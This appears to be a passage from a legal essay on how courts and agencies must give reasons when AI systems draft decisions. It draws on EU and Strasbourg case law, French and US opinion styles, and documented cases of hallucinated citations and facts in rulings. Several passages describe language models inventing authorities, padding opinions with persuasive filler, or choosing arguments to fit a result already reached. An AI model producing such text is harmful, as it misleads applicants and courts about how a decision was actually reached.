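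The standard test comes from *Commission v Sytraval* (1998). The Commission had rejected a complaint by French security companies that a subsidiary of the post office was receiving unlawful state aid. The EU's lower court annulled that decision, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It held that reasons must show clearly and unequivocally how the institution reached its decision, so that the people concerned can learn why and a court can review it. The detail required depends on the measure, its context and the interests at stake. The Commission had to explain why the main facts and legal arguments in the complaint failed to show any aid, but it did not have to discuss every fact, or points that were plainly irrelevant or secondary.

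This resembles the Strasbourg rule about decisive arguments, but the Court of Justice will also annul a decision that answers an important argument in too little detail. In *Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011), the Commission had fined the oil company Elf Aquitaine and its subsidiary 45 million euros over the subsidiary's part in a price-fixing cartel. Elf had argued in detail that it did not control the subsidiary's conduct. The Court found that the Commission's reply consisted of repetitive assertions and denials with no detail, and annulled the decision as far as it concerned Elf. A language model asked for a firm rejection can easily produce a page of such assertions and denials.

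*Elf Aquitaine* also confirmed that the person concerned must in principle receive the reasons together with the decision, and that an institution cannot cure their absence by supplying them later in court. An authority that uses AI must therefore include the grounds in its decision letter, even if the system could generate a better explanation when the applicant sues. US law separately bars after-the-fact reasons.

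*Technische Universität München* (1991) links the duty to give reasons to the way a decision is made. A German university had imported an electron microscope from Japan and asked for an exemption from customs duty. The Commission consulted a group of experts and decided that the university did not qualify because European manufacturers made an equivalent instrument. The Court of Justice held that an authority with discretion must examine all relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The Commission had breached all three duties. Its experts lacked the necessary technical knowledge, and the university had no chance to put its case to them.

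This judgment may be the most useful of the EU judgments for AI-assisted decisions, because it lets an applicant challenge how carefully the authority examined the case as well as how it worded its reasons. An official who copies a recommendation without opening the file has not examined the case carefully, however good the letter is. Fink and Gentile add that the authority must reflect the applicant's views in its reasons. They leave open whether an automated tool can hear the applicant or whether a human must do so.

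### When nobody can trace the result

Officials can state the reasons for a decision only if they can find out what those reasons are. Fink and Gentile give the example of a traveller refused entry because an AI system classified them as a security risk. If the system is too opaque for the officer to learn which factors mattered, the officer can only report the classification, and Fink and Gentile think this does not satisfy Article 41.

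In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), the Dutch authorities had refused visas because other member states objected to the applicants. The standard form they used did not name the objecting state. The Court of Justice held that a refusal must identify that state and the specific ground of its objection, along with the essence of the reasons where appropriate. The case concerned human advice, but the same reasoning seems to prevent an authority from relying on an AI system's score without explaining it.

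The Court addressed self-learning systems in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). An EU directive lets authorities screen airline booking data for possible terrorists and serious criminals by comparing it with "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this wording rules out systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI may make it impossible to understand why a program flagged a particular passenger. The passenger could then lose the right to an effective remedy, and in particular the ability to show that the result was discriminatory.

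The first holding is narrow. It interprets one word in one directive, and it covers only systems that keep changing after release. A language model whose internal numbers stay fixed while officials use it is not self-learning in this sense. This is less clear if the authority lets the model retrieve its own recent rulings as examples, because the pattern of results can then shift without anyone deciding that it should. The concern about opacity is broader, applying equally to fixed and changing models, and to benefit refusals as well as airport searches.

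The judgment also sets different requirements for the administrative procedure and for court. During the administrative procedure, passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to sue, but the authority need not show them the criteria. If they sue, the court must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works, and so must the passengers unless state security prevents it.

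Italy's Council of State had ruled similarly in 2019, in a case about teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to schools far from home. It accepted that the ministry could use an algorithm, but ruled for the teachers because they could not find out how it had reached their assignments. That program applied written rules that could in principle have been disclosed, whereas a language model has no such list of rules to disclose.

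Fink and Finck's article *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022) concludes that the EU duty to give reasons is a useful starting point for automated decisions but leaves several matters unclear, and that neither EU data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, gave people a limited right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

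Fink (2021), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice*, identifies two separate obstacles, opacity and automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency of people to trust a computer's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. An official with this bias can write a proper justification that in substance still amounts to "because the machine said so". Better technical explanations would help with opacity, but might have little effect on an official who was going to agree anyway. Fink therefore suggests that authorities should have to explain how they considered other information and alternative outcomes. The suggestion is sensible, but it predates today's drafting tools, and a language model can now write a convincing paragraph about alternatives that no one considered.

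Fink also asks how detailed the reasons must be, and thinks legislatures should decide this in advance because people need to know it in order to sue. Lawyers who think a sufficient justification protects people see no need for a special rule, but *Ligue des droits humains* weakens their argument where someone suspects discrimination. Galetta (2023) is fairly optimistic that automated systems can satisfy the principles of good administration, but says human review requires detailed reasons about the data the systems used. Lancos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, considers the EU's existing protections fragmented. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compares national reports and finds that automation changes the traditional guarantees without abolishing them.

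### Formal and substantive duties

Distinguishing two kinds of duty clarifies much of this case law. A *formal* duty requires reasons to exist and to cover everything they must. A *substantive* duty also requires them to be sound, meaning that the facts are accurate, the law is correct and the conclusion follows.

The European duties are mostly formal. The Strasbourg Court refused in *Ruiz Torija* to decide whether the argument about the time limit had merit, and in *Van de Hurk* it declined to assess how well the tribunal had answered. In *Sytraval*, the Court of Justice treated the adequacy of reasons as separate from their correctness. An applicant before the EU courts must therefore challenge incorrect reasons on another ground, such as an error of fact. Where the institution has wide discretion, the EU courts correct only manifest errors of assessment.

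Brazil has gone further towards a substantive duty. Under its 2015 Code of Civil Procedure, a judgment counts as unreasoned if it repeats a statute without connecting it to the case, cites a precedent without showing why it applies, gives grounds that could justify any other decision, or fails to confront every argument capable of undermining the conclusion. This is a good list of faults to look for in machine-written opinions. However, such strict duties also give losing parties more to appeal about, and some will appeal simply because they disagree with the reasoning.

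International courts have good reasons to keep to a formal test. Judges in Strasbourg cannot retry an eviction from Madrid, and Bernhardt feared that even the modest rule in *Ruiz Torija* would draw them into national law. But a formal test works partly because we assume that a human judge who answers an argument has almost certainly read it, which makes the answer decent evidence of thought. This inference is much weaker with a language model, because the model can produce an answer to every argument on request, and the judge who signs may have read none of the arguments.

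### One ruling on five arguments

In a hypothetical case, a landlord asks a court to evict a tenant who owes three months' rent. The tenancy statute lets the court order eviction only if the landlord posted a written warning at least fourteen days before suing. The landlord sued on 20 March and produced a warning letter dated 3 March. The tenant makes five arguments:

1. He fell behind because he lost his job.
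2. The landlord wants to let the flat to someone else at a higher rent.
3. The landlord accepted late payments for years without complaint.
4. The claim form misspells the tenant's surname.
5. The warning came too late. The tenant encloses a photograph of the envelope, postmarked 13 March.

Under this statute, the first four arguments cannot change the result, so the court may deal with them together in a sentence or two. The fifth is decisive because, if the landlord posted the warning on 13 March, only seven days passed before the claim, and the court must dismiss the claim. The tenant raised this point clearly and supplied evidence. The court cannot resolve it by finding that he owes the rent, since the warning is a separate legal condition.

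An AI system drafts the judgment and a judge signs it. The table shows how four possible drafts would fare. Each answers the first four arguments well, in about 1,500 words of clear prose.

| What the draft says about the warning | Formal duty under Article 6 | Substantive duty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it orders eviction | Fails | Fails |
| The argument is "unconvincing", and it orders eviction | Probably fails | Fails |
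| The postmark reads 3 March, so seventeen days passed, and it orders eviction | Usually passes | Fails |
| The postmark reads 13 March, so seven days passed, and it dismisses the claim | Passes | Passes |

The silent draft repeats the mistake in *Ruiz Torija*, and its length does not make up for the omission. A careless reader might miss it because 1,500 words on job loss and late payments make the draft look thorough, but checking the answers against the tenant's list would reveal it in a minute.

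The second draft is harder to assess. It mentions the argument, and *Van de Hurk* discourages close inspection of how well a court replied. But in *Ruiz Torija* the judges also objected that no one could tell what the appeal court's reasons were, and the tenant cannot tell from "unconvincing" whether the court doubted the photograph or misunderstood the deadline. An EU institution that dealt with a decisive argument in this way would probably lose under *Elf Aquitaine*.

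The third draft is the most worrying. It identifies the decisive argument, cites the right rule, refers to the evidence and does the subtraction correctly, but the system misread one digit, so the result is wrong and the tenant loses his home. The draft is adequate under a formal test, which doesn't require the reasons to be true. The exception in *Moreira Ferreira* might apply, because the error is plain from the photograph and decides the case, but the threshold is high and a judgment from Strasbourg would take several years. The tenant's realistic remedy is a national appeal court that can look at the envelope. The reasons at least help him there, because they commit the court to the date of 3 March, which anyone with the photograph can show is wrong.

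A court can move a system from the first draft to the third just by telling it to address every argument separately. The system will then rarely omit an argument, but it will still misread postmarks. The formal tests will find fewer violations even if the rulings are no more accurate. They will still catch an AI adjudicator that gives only a score or boilerplate that would suit any tenant, and an authority that sends its reasons after the decision.

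Neither duty, as the table applies it, detects a hidden cause like the postcode in the benefit case. A tenant who suspects one would need evidence from outside the text. Under *Helle*, the tenant could try to prove that the judge never considered the decisive argument. A log showing that the judge signed the ruling forty seconds after the draft appeared would help. The duty of careful examination allows a similar challenge against an authority bound by EU law.

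## Choosing between a short deductive opinion and a long discursive one

European law requires a court to answer the decisive arguments, but the court can do so in one paragraph or fifty. French courts traditionally deduced the result from a statute in a single sentence, while the US Supreme Court argues for its result over many pages. An AI system can write either kind of opinion on request, so its designers have to choose.

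### Two real judgments

In February 1995 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, decided whether a cyclist whom a car had left in a vegetative state could recover damages for her personal injury. Lasser (2003) translates the full ruling in *Anticipating Three Models of Judicial Control, Debate and Legitimacy*. The ruling opens with article 1382 of the Civil Code and the rule that whoever causes damage must repair all of it. It then gives the facts and explains that the appeal court refused damages because the victim could feel neither pain nor the loss of life's pleasures. Finally, it holds that a vegetative state does not exclude any type of compensation, and quashes the refusal. The ruling is a single sentence, divided into clauses that begin with "whereas".

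The clause about vegetative states decides the case, but the Court offers no argument for it. Yet the appeal court's opposing view was coherent, since compensation for suffering seems to presuppose someone who suffers. The argument for the clause appeared in a commentary by the law professor Yves Chartier, which the law reports printed after the ruling. Chartier explained that the judges had made an ethical choice to protect human dignity and had brought their chamber into line with the Court's criminal chamber.

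*Brentwood Academy* (2001) is typical of the discursive form. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an association running school sports in Tennessee counted as part of the state, because public school officials largely controlled it. The dissenters preferred a more formal test based on an explicit legal tie to the government. Justice David Souter replied for the majority that governments would evade such a test so easily that the doctrine "would vanish". Even a reader who disagrees with Souter knows which alternative the majority rejected and why.

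### Why the French courts changed

The single-sentence judgment goes back to the French Revolution. In 1790 the legislature created a court to make sure that other courts applied statutes uniformly, but gave it no power to interpret them. Matet (2022), in *La réforme de la rédaction des arrêts en France*, explains that short rulings, modelled on statutes, preserved the idea that the judge was only the mouth of the law.

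That idea became hard to sustain once the Cour de cassation began testing French law against the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg Court also criticised its thin reasons. In *Z.B. v. France* (2021), for example, it remarked that fuller reasons would have made the French judges' treatment of a free speech argument easier to understand. By then nearly all the rulings were online, where few readers knew the conventions for writing them. The Cour de cassation's president, Soulard, writes in *De la rédaction en style direct à la motivation enrichie* that even scholars read the same ruling differently, and that foreign lawyers had trouble following it at all.

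The Conseil d'État, France's supreme administrative court, changed first. In 2012 it began a one-year experiment with ordinary sentences, which it let run far longer (Deumier 2019, *Attendu que la phrase unique est progressivement abandonnée*). Since 1 January 2019 all administrative courts have written in this "direct style". Its drafting guide, the *Vade-mecum sur la rédaction des décisions de la juridiction administrative* (2018), describes drafting as seeking a balance between sometimes conflicting demands. The guide keeps the syllogism, the deduction of a result from a rule and the facts, and limits paragraphs to half a page. But the Conseil d'État still declines to cite its own precedents because, it says, French tradition does not allow it.

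The Cour de cassation followed on 1 October 2019. Bertrand Louvel, then its president, said in a speech that the change would replace a terse style that only insiders could understand (published by AHJUCAF, an association of French-speaking supreme courts, 2022). Rulings now have numbered paragraphs in three parts: the facts and procedure, the examination of the grounds of appeal, and the result. The Court sets out each ground, or group of grounds, immediately before its answer, so readers can quickly see whether it has left one unanswered. Matet acknowledges that these changes did not alter how the judges reason.

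*Enriched* reasoning does change the content. A traditional ruling stated a principle and tested the lower court's decision against it. An enriched ruling also justifies the principle. The judges may explain how they interpreted the statute, how it has changed over time, which precedents support their reading and which serious alternatives they rejected. For example, in 2023 the Court openly relied on a decision of the UK Supreme Court in cases about crimes committed in Syria. If the 1995 judges had enriched their ruling, they would have had to defend the clause about vegetative states themselves.

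The Court writes enriched rulings mainly when it overrules its own case law, settles a question of principle, tests French law against a treaty, refers a question to the EU Court of Justice or expects wide public interest. It cannot write one in every case, because it cannot choose its appeals and receives about 26,000 a year. Matet reports 30 enriched rulings in 2019, 71 in 2020 and 92 in 2021. The 2021 figure is about one for every 280 appeals.

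Much of the praise for the reforms comes from the judges who made them. Soulard says the new rulings are easier to translate and easier for foreign judges to understand. Deumier was more reserved, recalling that the first commentators were disappointed to find only a change of style when France's Constitutional Council abruptly stopped writing each decision as a single sentence in 2016. Deumier thought the new style at least made better explanations possible. In Les Petites Affiches (2026), Ronan Pons studies how the Cour de cassation cited precedents from 2017 to 2024. Citations are a reasonable measure of openness, but they don't measure whether losing parties now understand why they lost.

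The Cour de cassation has also debated whether an enriched ruling should end with a short, anonymous statement of the minority's view. Opponents say this would breach the secrecy of deliberation and weaken the ruling's authority. *Renforcer la confiance dans le processus de décision* (2025), a report by one of the Court's working groups, treats enriched reasoning and separate opinions together.

### Deliberation behind the short ruling

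Lasser argues that French judges deliberated at length but out of public view, although their old rulings give the impression that they hardly deliberated. In every case, a reporting judge proposed a solution to the other judges in writing. An advocate general, a judicial officer who speaks for the public interest, then argued for a solution as well. Both discussed precedents, scholarship, social needs and fairness with a frankness absent from the rulings. The law reports printed only a handful of these texts each year.

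Lasser argues that the French accepted short rulings because they trusted the institution that produced them. The state selected its judges by competitive examination, trained them in one school and promoted them on their superiors' assessments. American judges have no comparable training or career ladder, so they have to earn that trust through the arguments in their opinions.

This account needs two qualifications. The Cour de cassation (2009) announced that databases could now include the advocates general's submissions and the neutral part of the reporting judges' reports, at least for cases it published in its Bulletin. In *Questioning judicial deliberations*, a review of Lasser's later book, Komárek argues that French legitimacy depends far more on the interplay between the Court and the legislature than on how the state selects its jurists.

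Neither explanation applies to an AI system that writes in the old French style. The system has not had a judicial career, no colleague has argued with it, and no legislature follows its rulings one by one. Its single-sentence opinions would copy the least informative part of the French model without the features that made people willing to accept it.

The EU Court of Justice's practice falls between the two forms. In 2003 Lasser described its judgments as three or four pages long, unsigned and without dissents. They summarised the parties' arguments and cited earlier cases, but rejected arguments with the set phrase "That argument cannot be accepted", usually followed by reasons. At that time the Court also published an advocate general's opinion in every case, written in the first person and full of phrases such as "it seems to me".

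### How the forms compare when a machine writes

A short ruling contains few statements, but a checker can test most of them against the statute or the file. A long opinion usually contains more testable statements, but the checker first has to find them among many that nobody can test. This is a strong argument for the short form when an authority can spend only minutes checking each of most of its rulings.

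Long opinions are better for explaining value choices, though the advantage is smaller than one might expect. In a short ruling, judges make the choice in how they state the rule or describe the facts, without showing the reader that they had a choice. A long opinion can discuss it openly, as Souter did. But Lasser found that in recent Supreme Court opinions, judges used the word "policy" almost exclusively to criticise other judges for relying on policy, and avoided discussing fairness openly. A language model trained on such opinions will probably avoid these discussions too, and present a preference as the result of a balancing test.

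A machine author differs most from a human one in how easily it can pad an opinion. Deumier reports a fear that French judges, once they no longer had to write each judgment as a single sentence, would drift into useless digressions and superfluous explanations. Human judges have limited time for padding, but a language model can add ten respectful paragraphs about the applicant's difficulties almost instantly, and these may persuade the applicant that someone weighed those difficulties. The short form leaves little room for such padding, but it can also mislead, though less seriously, because words like "whereas" and "it follows" can make a weak step look logically necessary.

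A short opinion gives later decision-makers a clear rule but leaves its scope uncertain. An official who reads the 1995 ruling knows that a vegetative state does not exclude any type of compensation, but not whether the same holds for a patient who spent two days in a coma. A long opinion explains the rule's purpose, which helps with such cases, but often leaves the rule itself vague. After *Brentwood Academy*, a trial judge knows that heavy involvement by public officials matters, but not how much is enough.

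### Structured explanations

Some researchers want AI systems to set out their reasons in a fixed structure, with prose only as a supplement. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) compares several such structures. Rule-based explanations ("if the claim is late, then refuse") resemble the French syllogism, and example-based ones compare the case with earlier cases, as common-law judges do. Prajescu and Confalonieri prefer argumentation-based explanations, which list the arguments on both sides and record which argument attacks which. In the basic version, an argument is accepted only if every argument attacking it is rejected.

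A further version labels each argument with the value it serves and ranks the values. An attack then fails if its target serves a higher-ranked value than the attacker. In one case that Prajescu and Confalonieri invented, a customer demands a refund for a payment he did not authorise, and the bank answers that the payment passed the proper security checks. The demand serves customer protection and the answer serves fairness. They rank customer protection first, so the customer wins. If customer protection moves to last place and nothing else changes, the bank wins. A discursive opinion can spread this choice of values over several pages, but here it is a single line that the bank can read and dispute.

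The structure also makes mistakes easier to find. Prajescu and Confalonieri write that the bank's arguments defeat two of the customer's, both about weak security, but nothing in their own list attacks those two. The error does not change who wins, and anyone with the list can find it in a minute.

They argue for the method on conceptual grounds and did not test it on judges or applicants. A more serious problem is that if a language model fills in the arguments and their ranking after it has reached a result, it can choose them to fit, and the diagram is then a rationalization. The arguments and ranking constrain the result only if a separate program calculates it from them. Even then, an applicant's postcode could influence which arguments the model enters.

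Structured reasons also need properly identified rules. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that models with retrieval tools still cite real provisions in the wrong version or out of context. One clause of Brazil's constitution, for example, names religious bodies but has no legal effect without the opening words of its article, which bar the state from taxing them. De Martim's argument is theoretical, but it suggests that, apart from any check that the citation is genuine, a ruling should identify the version in force on the relevant date, the provision's place in the statute and the act that gave it force.

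### One ruling in both forms

Suppose the applicant who claimed unemployment benefit four days late appeals to a tribunal, and the statute excuses delay for "good cause". An AI system drafts the ruling, first in the old French form:

> Given section 12 of the Benefits Act; whereas claims are due within 30 days of losing a job, and only an obstacle lasting until the deadline excuses delay; whereas the applicant lost the job on 1 March and claimed on 4 April, 34 days later; whereas the applicant's hospital stay ended on 6 March; on these grounds, the claim is refused.

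The second draft takes the common-law form. One member of the tribunal dissents, and *Moreau* is an earlier ruling.

> The applicant claimed four days late and asks us to excuse the delay because of a hospital stay. In *Moreau* we excused a claimant who was in hospital on the last day. Our colleague would extend that to any illness. We disagree because deadlines let the fund plan, and this applicant had over three weeks left after discharge. We refuse the claim.

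Each draft has about 60 words. The table lists every statement that someone could prove wrong with the file, the statute, a calendar or another opinion.

| Checkable statement | French form | Common-law form |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the time limit | 30 days | – |
| Date the job ended | 1 March | – |
| Date of the claim | 4 April | – |
| Size of the delay | 34 days after the job loss | Four days late |
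| Time left after hospital | Discharged on 6 March | Over three weeks |
| What excuses delay | An obstacle lasting until the deadline | – |
| What the earlier ruling decided | – | Excused a claimant in hospital on the last day |
| What the applicant argued | – | The hospital stay |
| What the dissenter argued | – | Any illness is enough |
| **Total** | **6** | **5** |

The totals are close, but two of the five statements in the common-law draft only report what other people argued. A clerk can confirm the whole calculation in the French draft from three documents. But that draft also hides the decisive choice, because the statute's test is "good cause" and the system has replaced it with a much stricter one, stated as if it were a plain fact like the dates. The common-law draft shows that the tribunal had a choice and justifies its decision by the fund's need to plan. But it would not help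 an official decide the case of an applicant who left hospital two days before the deadline, who would clearly lose under the French draft.

A fuller version would keep the six statements and add two sentences, one on why "good cause" requires an obstacle that lasts until the deadline and one on why the tribunal rejected the dissenter's reading. The applicant could then challenge the strict test, and the next official could still apply it.

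### Matching the form to the decision

The short form suits decisions that apply a settled rule, such as an income threshold or a fixed filing date, to the facts. It should use ordinary sentences and numbered paragraphs, and cite the file for each fact. One reason the Conseil d'État gives for its own reform is that citizens should understand why they won or lost, and a chain of "whereas" clauses does not help them do that.

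When the adjudicator interprets an open term like "good cause", exercises discretion or departs from an earlier ruling, the decision needs fuller reasons for that step, but not for any arithmetic. A full discursive opinion is best when a panel decides a new question of principle, especially if its members disagree. The members should settle the arguments themselves before an AI system drafts the opinion, since a model can write equally persuasive prose for either side.

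The Cour de cassation already sorts its cases in a similar way. Since September 2020 it has put appeals with an obvious answer on a fast track, new or recurring questions on a slow one, and the rest on a middle track. An authority could copy this, but a person should check the sorting, because an AI system that mistakes a difficult case for a routine one will also write a short ruling, where the mistake is hardest to see.

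## Checking that the cited authorities and facts are real

A language model can cite rulings that do not exist and state facts that are not in the file. Lawyers call this invented material *hallucinations*. Readers normally assume that an opinion's citations are real and that its facts come from the file, and an invented case name can look right.

### Four faults and how to find them

A *fabricated citation* refers to an authority that does not exist or does not contain what the writer attributes to it. A ruling can also rely on a fact that is not in the *record*, meaning the documents and evidence the adjudicator had when it decided. If an AI system drafts another refusal of the unemployment claim that came four days late, the draft could go wrong in four ways.

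| Fault | In the draft | How to find it | Does a database lookup find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority does not exist | It cites a 2019 ruling that no court gave | Search an official database | Yes |
| The quotation is false | It cites a real ruling but quotes a sentence that is not in it | Search the full text for the quoted words | No |
| The authority does not support the point | It cites a real ruling on late appeals as if it covered late claims | Read the ruling | No |
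| The fact is not in the record | It gives the wrong date for the discharge from hospital | Compare it with the hospital certificate | No |

Even looking up a case takes some care, because an invented case can carry a number that belongs to a real one. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a divorce appeal, the Georgia Court of Appeals searched for one suspicious case by its name, then its citation and finally its supposed holding, and found nothing.

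Looking up citations doesn't help when the writer gives none. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports on a Canadian tribunal that took away a man's refugee status because he had been convicted of harassment in Hungary. The main question was whether harassment is a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention. The tribunal quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was, but did not name the case. In November 2026 Judge Angus Grant found that the quotation appeared nowhere in the Federal Court's rulings, and sent the case back. Grant would have overlooked a forgotten citation, or an accurate paraphrase without one, but not an invented quotation that settled the main question.

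Nobody in that case suggested AI was involved. The man's lawyer suspects carelessness, and the tribunal tells its members not to use AI. Authorities should therefore also check rulings that people drafted.

Checking whether a real authority supports the point takes longer than checking that it exists, because someone has to read it. Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* describes a case in which a lawyer used a research tool built for immigration law. The tool's output included two cases that did not exist and cited a real one for something it did not decide. A lookup would have caught the two fake cases but not the misuse of the real one.

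To verify facts, the checker needs the file and has to read each cited document as well as confirm that it exists. In the eviction example, the envelope was in the file, but the system had misread the postmark.

### How common the errors are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few judicial decisions where AI use was only alleged. The total was about 712 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

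New cases have declined during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, and does not think hallucinations are a major problem. The decline is probably real, but the latest figure may rise as more decisions come to light. Courts also notice a nonexistent case more easily than a real case that does not support the point, so the count would fall if errors became subtler. Nearly all the entries concern what parties filed, so they provide little evidence of how often adjudicators make the same mistakes.

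Older studies did measure error rates. Watkins cites a test in which Stanford researchers put more than 200,000 legal questions to three early general-purpose models, including ChatGPT 3.5. The models hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. Specialised research tools that retrieve real documents hallucinated less often, at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

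Those rates are out of date because developers have since replaced the models that were tested. Charlotin's figures suggest that current tools do better, but they don't give a current rate, because nobody counts the citations that the tools get right. An authority should therefore measure its own tool on its own cases. If it checks every citation in 200 drafts with 30 citations each, it can estimate a 1% error rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point, provided the errors are independent.

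Even a low error rate per citation affects many opinions. If each citation is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that an opinion with *n* citations contains at least one false one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 30 citations and a 1% error rate, that is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

| Error rate per citation | Opinions with 30 citations that contain a false one | Letters with 3 citations that contain a false one |
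|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 26% | 3% |
| 5% | 79% | 14% |

A court whose opinions each cite 30 authorities would need an error rate of about one in 3,000 citations to keep 99% of its opinions free of false ones. A benefits office whose letters each cite three authorities could meet the same standard with a higher error rate, but at 1% it would still send out about 3,000 letters with false citations in every 100,000.

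In practice, errors cluster in the same document. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, 11 of the 15 citations in one brief were fictitious or irrelevant. If a tool's errors all fell in a few very bad opinions, a 1% error rate could affect as few as 1% of opinions instead of 26%. One false citation is therefore a good reason to check the rest of the citations in the same draft.

### Rulings with invented material

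On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix. Three weeks later, defence lawyers wrote to him about errors in the opinion. A letter from Grassley (2025), the chairman of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, lists them. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they had not made, and quoted decisions that did not contain the quoted words. It also said that courts had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. Checking only that the cited cases appeared in a database would not have caught these errors.

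Neals removed the opinion from the public docket the next day, and in August issued a new one that denied the defendants' motion to dismiss. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's unwritten policy, and that an early draft had gone out before the usual citation check. The judge has since put the ban in writing and tightened the review of drafts. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals replied by pointing to a footnote, but the part quoted in the reply mentions only a "preliminary draft" issued inadvertently, not false quotations.

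In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to a second letter from Grassley (2025), the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the statute, stated facts that the record did not support and relied on declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the case. The order also cited a case that does not exist, according to Our Tupelo's *US Senate chairman Grassley asks federal judge in Mississippi to explain*. The state attorney general's office pointed out the mistakes two days after the order, and Wingate replaced it the next day.

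Wingate (2025) gave much the same explanation as Neals. A law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and an early version went out without the usual review. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach it. The printouts would have exposed the nonexistent case, but only a comparison with the record could have exposed the four people who had no connection to the lawsuit.

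If the judges' explanation is right, both chambers had adequate checks, but someone was able to skip them. A filing system that blocked any ruling without a completed check would have stopped both faulty rulings. Both judges took the faulty versions off the public docket so that nobody would cite them, and Wingate refused the state's request to restore the original. Marking the old version "withdrawn" would have prevented most such citations while letting the public compare it with the replacement.

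In Georgia, a party's lawyer supplied the invented cases. Nimat Shahid had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice of the divorce by publication. The court refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order. On appeal, Shahid pointed out that the cases did not exist. The lawyer did not respond to this and asked for legal fees, citing another invented case.

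The Court of Appeals vacated the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed. An appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law when, as here, there is no transcript of the original hearing. Watkins held that the invented cases rebutted this presumption and made meaningful review impossible. Shahid therefore got a new hearing without having to show that she would have won.

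This is a better remedy than a corrected opinion when the false authority supported a decisive point. A judge who keeps the result and looks for real cases to replace the invented ones is writing reasons for a decision already made. Wingate maintained that the errors had not affected the core legal reasoning or the judgment. That may be true, but the replacement came within a day of the complaint, which left little time to reconsider.

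### Quebec's guidelines

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported on a Quebec Superior Court fraud judgment of more than $120 million. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, the defendants say the judgment cites invented Supreme Court of Canada rulings, and they have appealed. The appeal is their only remedy for now. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

The next month, the same court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on numerous AI-invented authorities and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days (Law360, *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*, 2026). *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) explains that the invented cases were central to the award, and that the court thought the arbitrator had in effect delegated writing the reasons.

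Quebec's courts then adopted joint guidelines for judges, described in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, to do some administrative work and to find information in sources they specify. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence, decide the outcome or formulate the reasons. They must verify whatever it produces. The courts wrote that "no error can be attributed to the tool used", and judges remain responsible for every fact, quotation and authority in the decision.

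That last rule matters more than the list of permitted uses because it makes judges responsible for the accuracy of citations even when they haven't used AI themselves. A judge in the position of the Georgia trial court, who never used an AI tool but signed a lawyer's draft, could comply with every restriction on AI and still issue a ruling that cites two invented cases.

### A refusal with someone else's job duties

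The clearest example of an invented fact comes from a Canadian immigration file. Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was working as a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. She applied for permanent residence, partly based on her Canadian work experience. The immigration department refused her application in late February 2026.

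Adé's application was refused because, according to the refusal letter, her job duties did not match the experience she claimed. Powell (2026), in *Immigration Corner*, reports that the duties in the letter were wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. Adé had done none of this work and had not mentioned it in her application.

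The department disclosed in a note at the bottom of the letter that it had used generative AI to help process the application. The Toronto Star, which broke the story, believed this was the first such disclosure in a Canadian immigration refusal. According to the Star's report, as quoted by haroldbasset in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the department also said in the note that an officer had verified all the generated content and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision.

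Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) quotes Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic: "I would love to see what the officer saw." The department replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no part in it. Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

The department's assurances are hard to reconcile with its letter. If the officer relied on a false description that the AI had generated, AI influenced the decision. If the officer had some other ground, the letter left it out. The published accounts don't prove that the AI system invented the duties, since a mix-up with another applicant's file would look the same. Either way, an officer who compared the letter with the application would have seen the mistake in about a minute.

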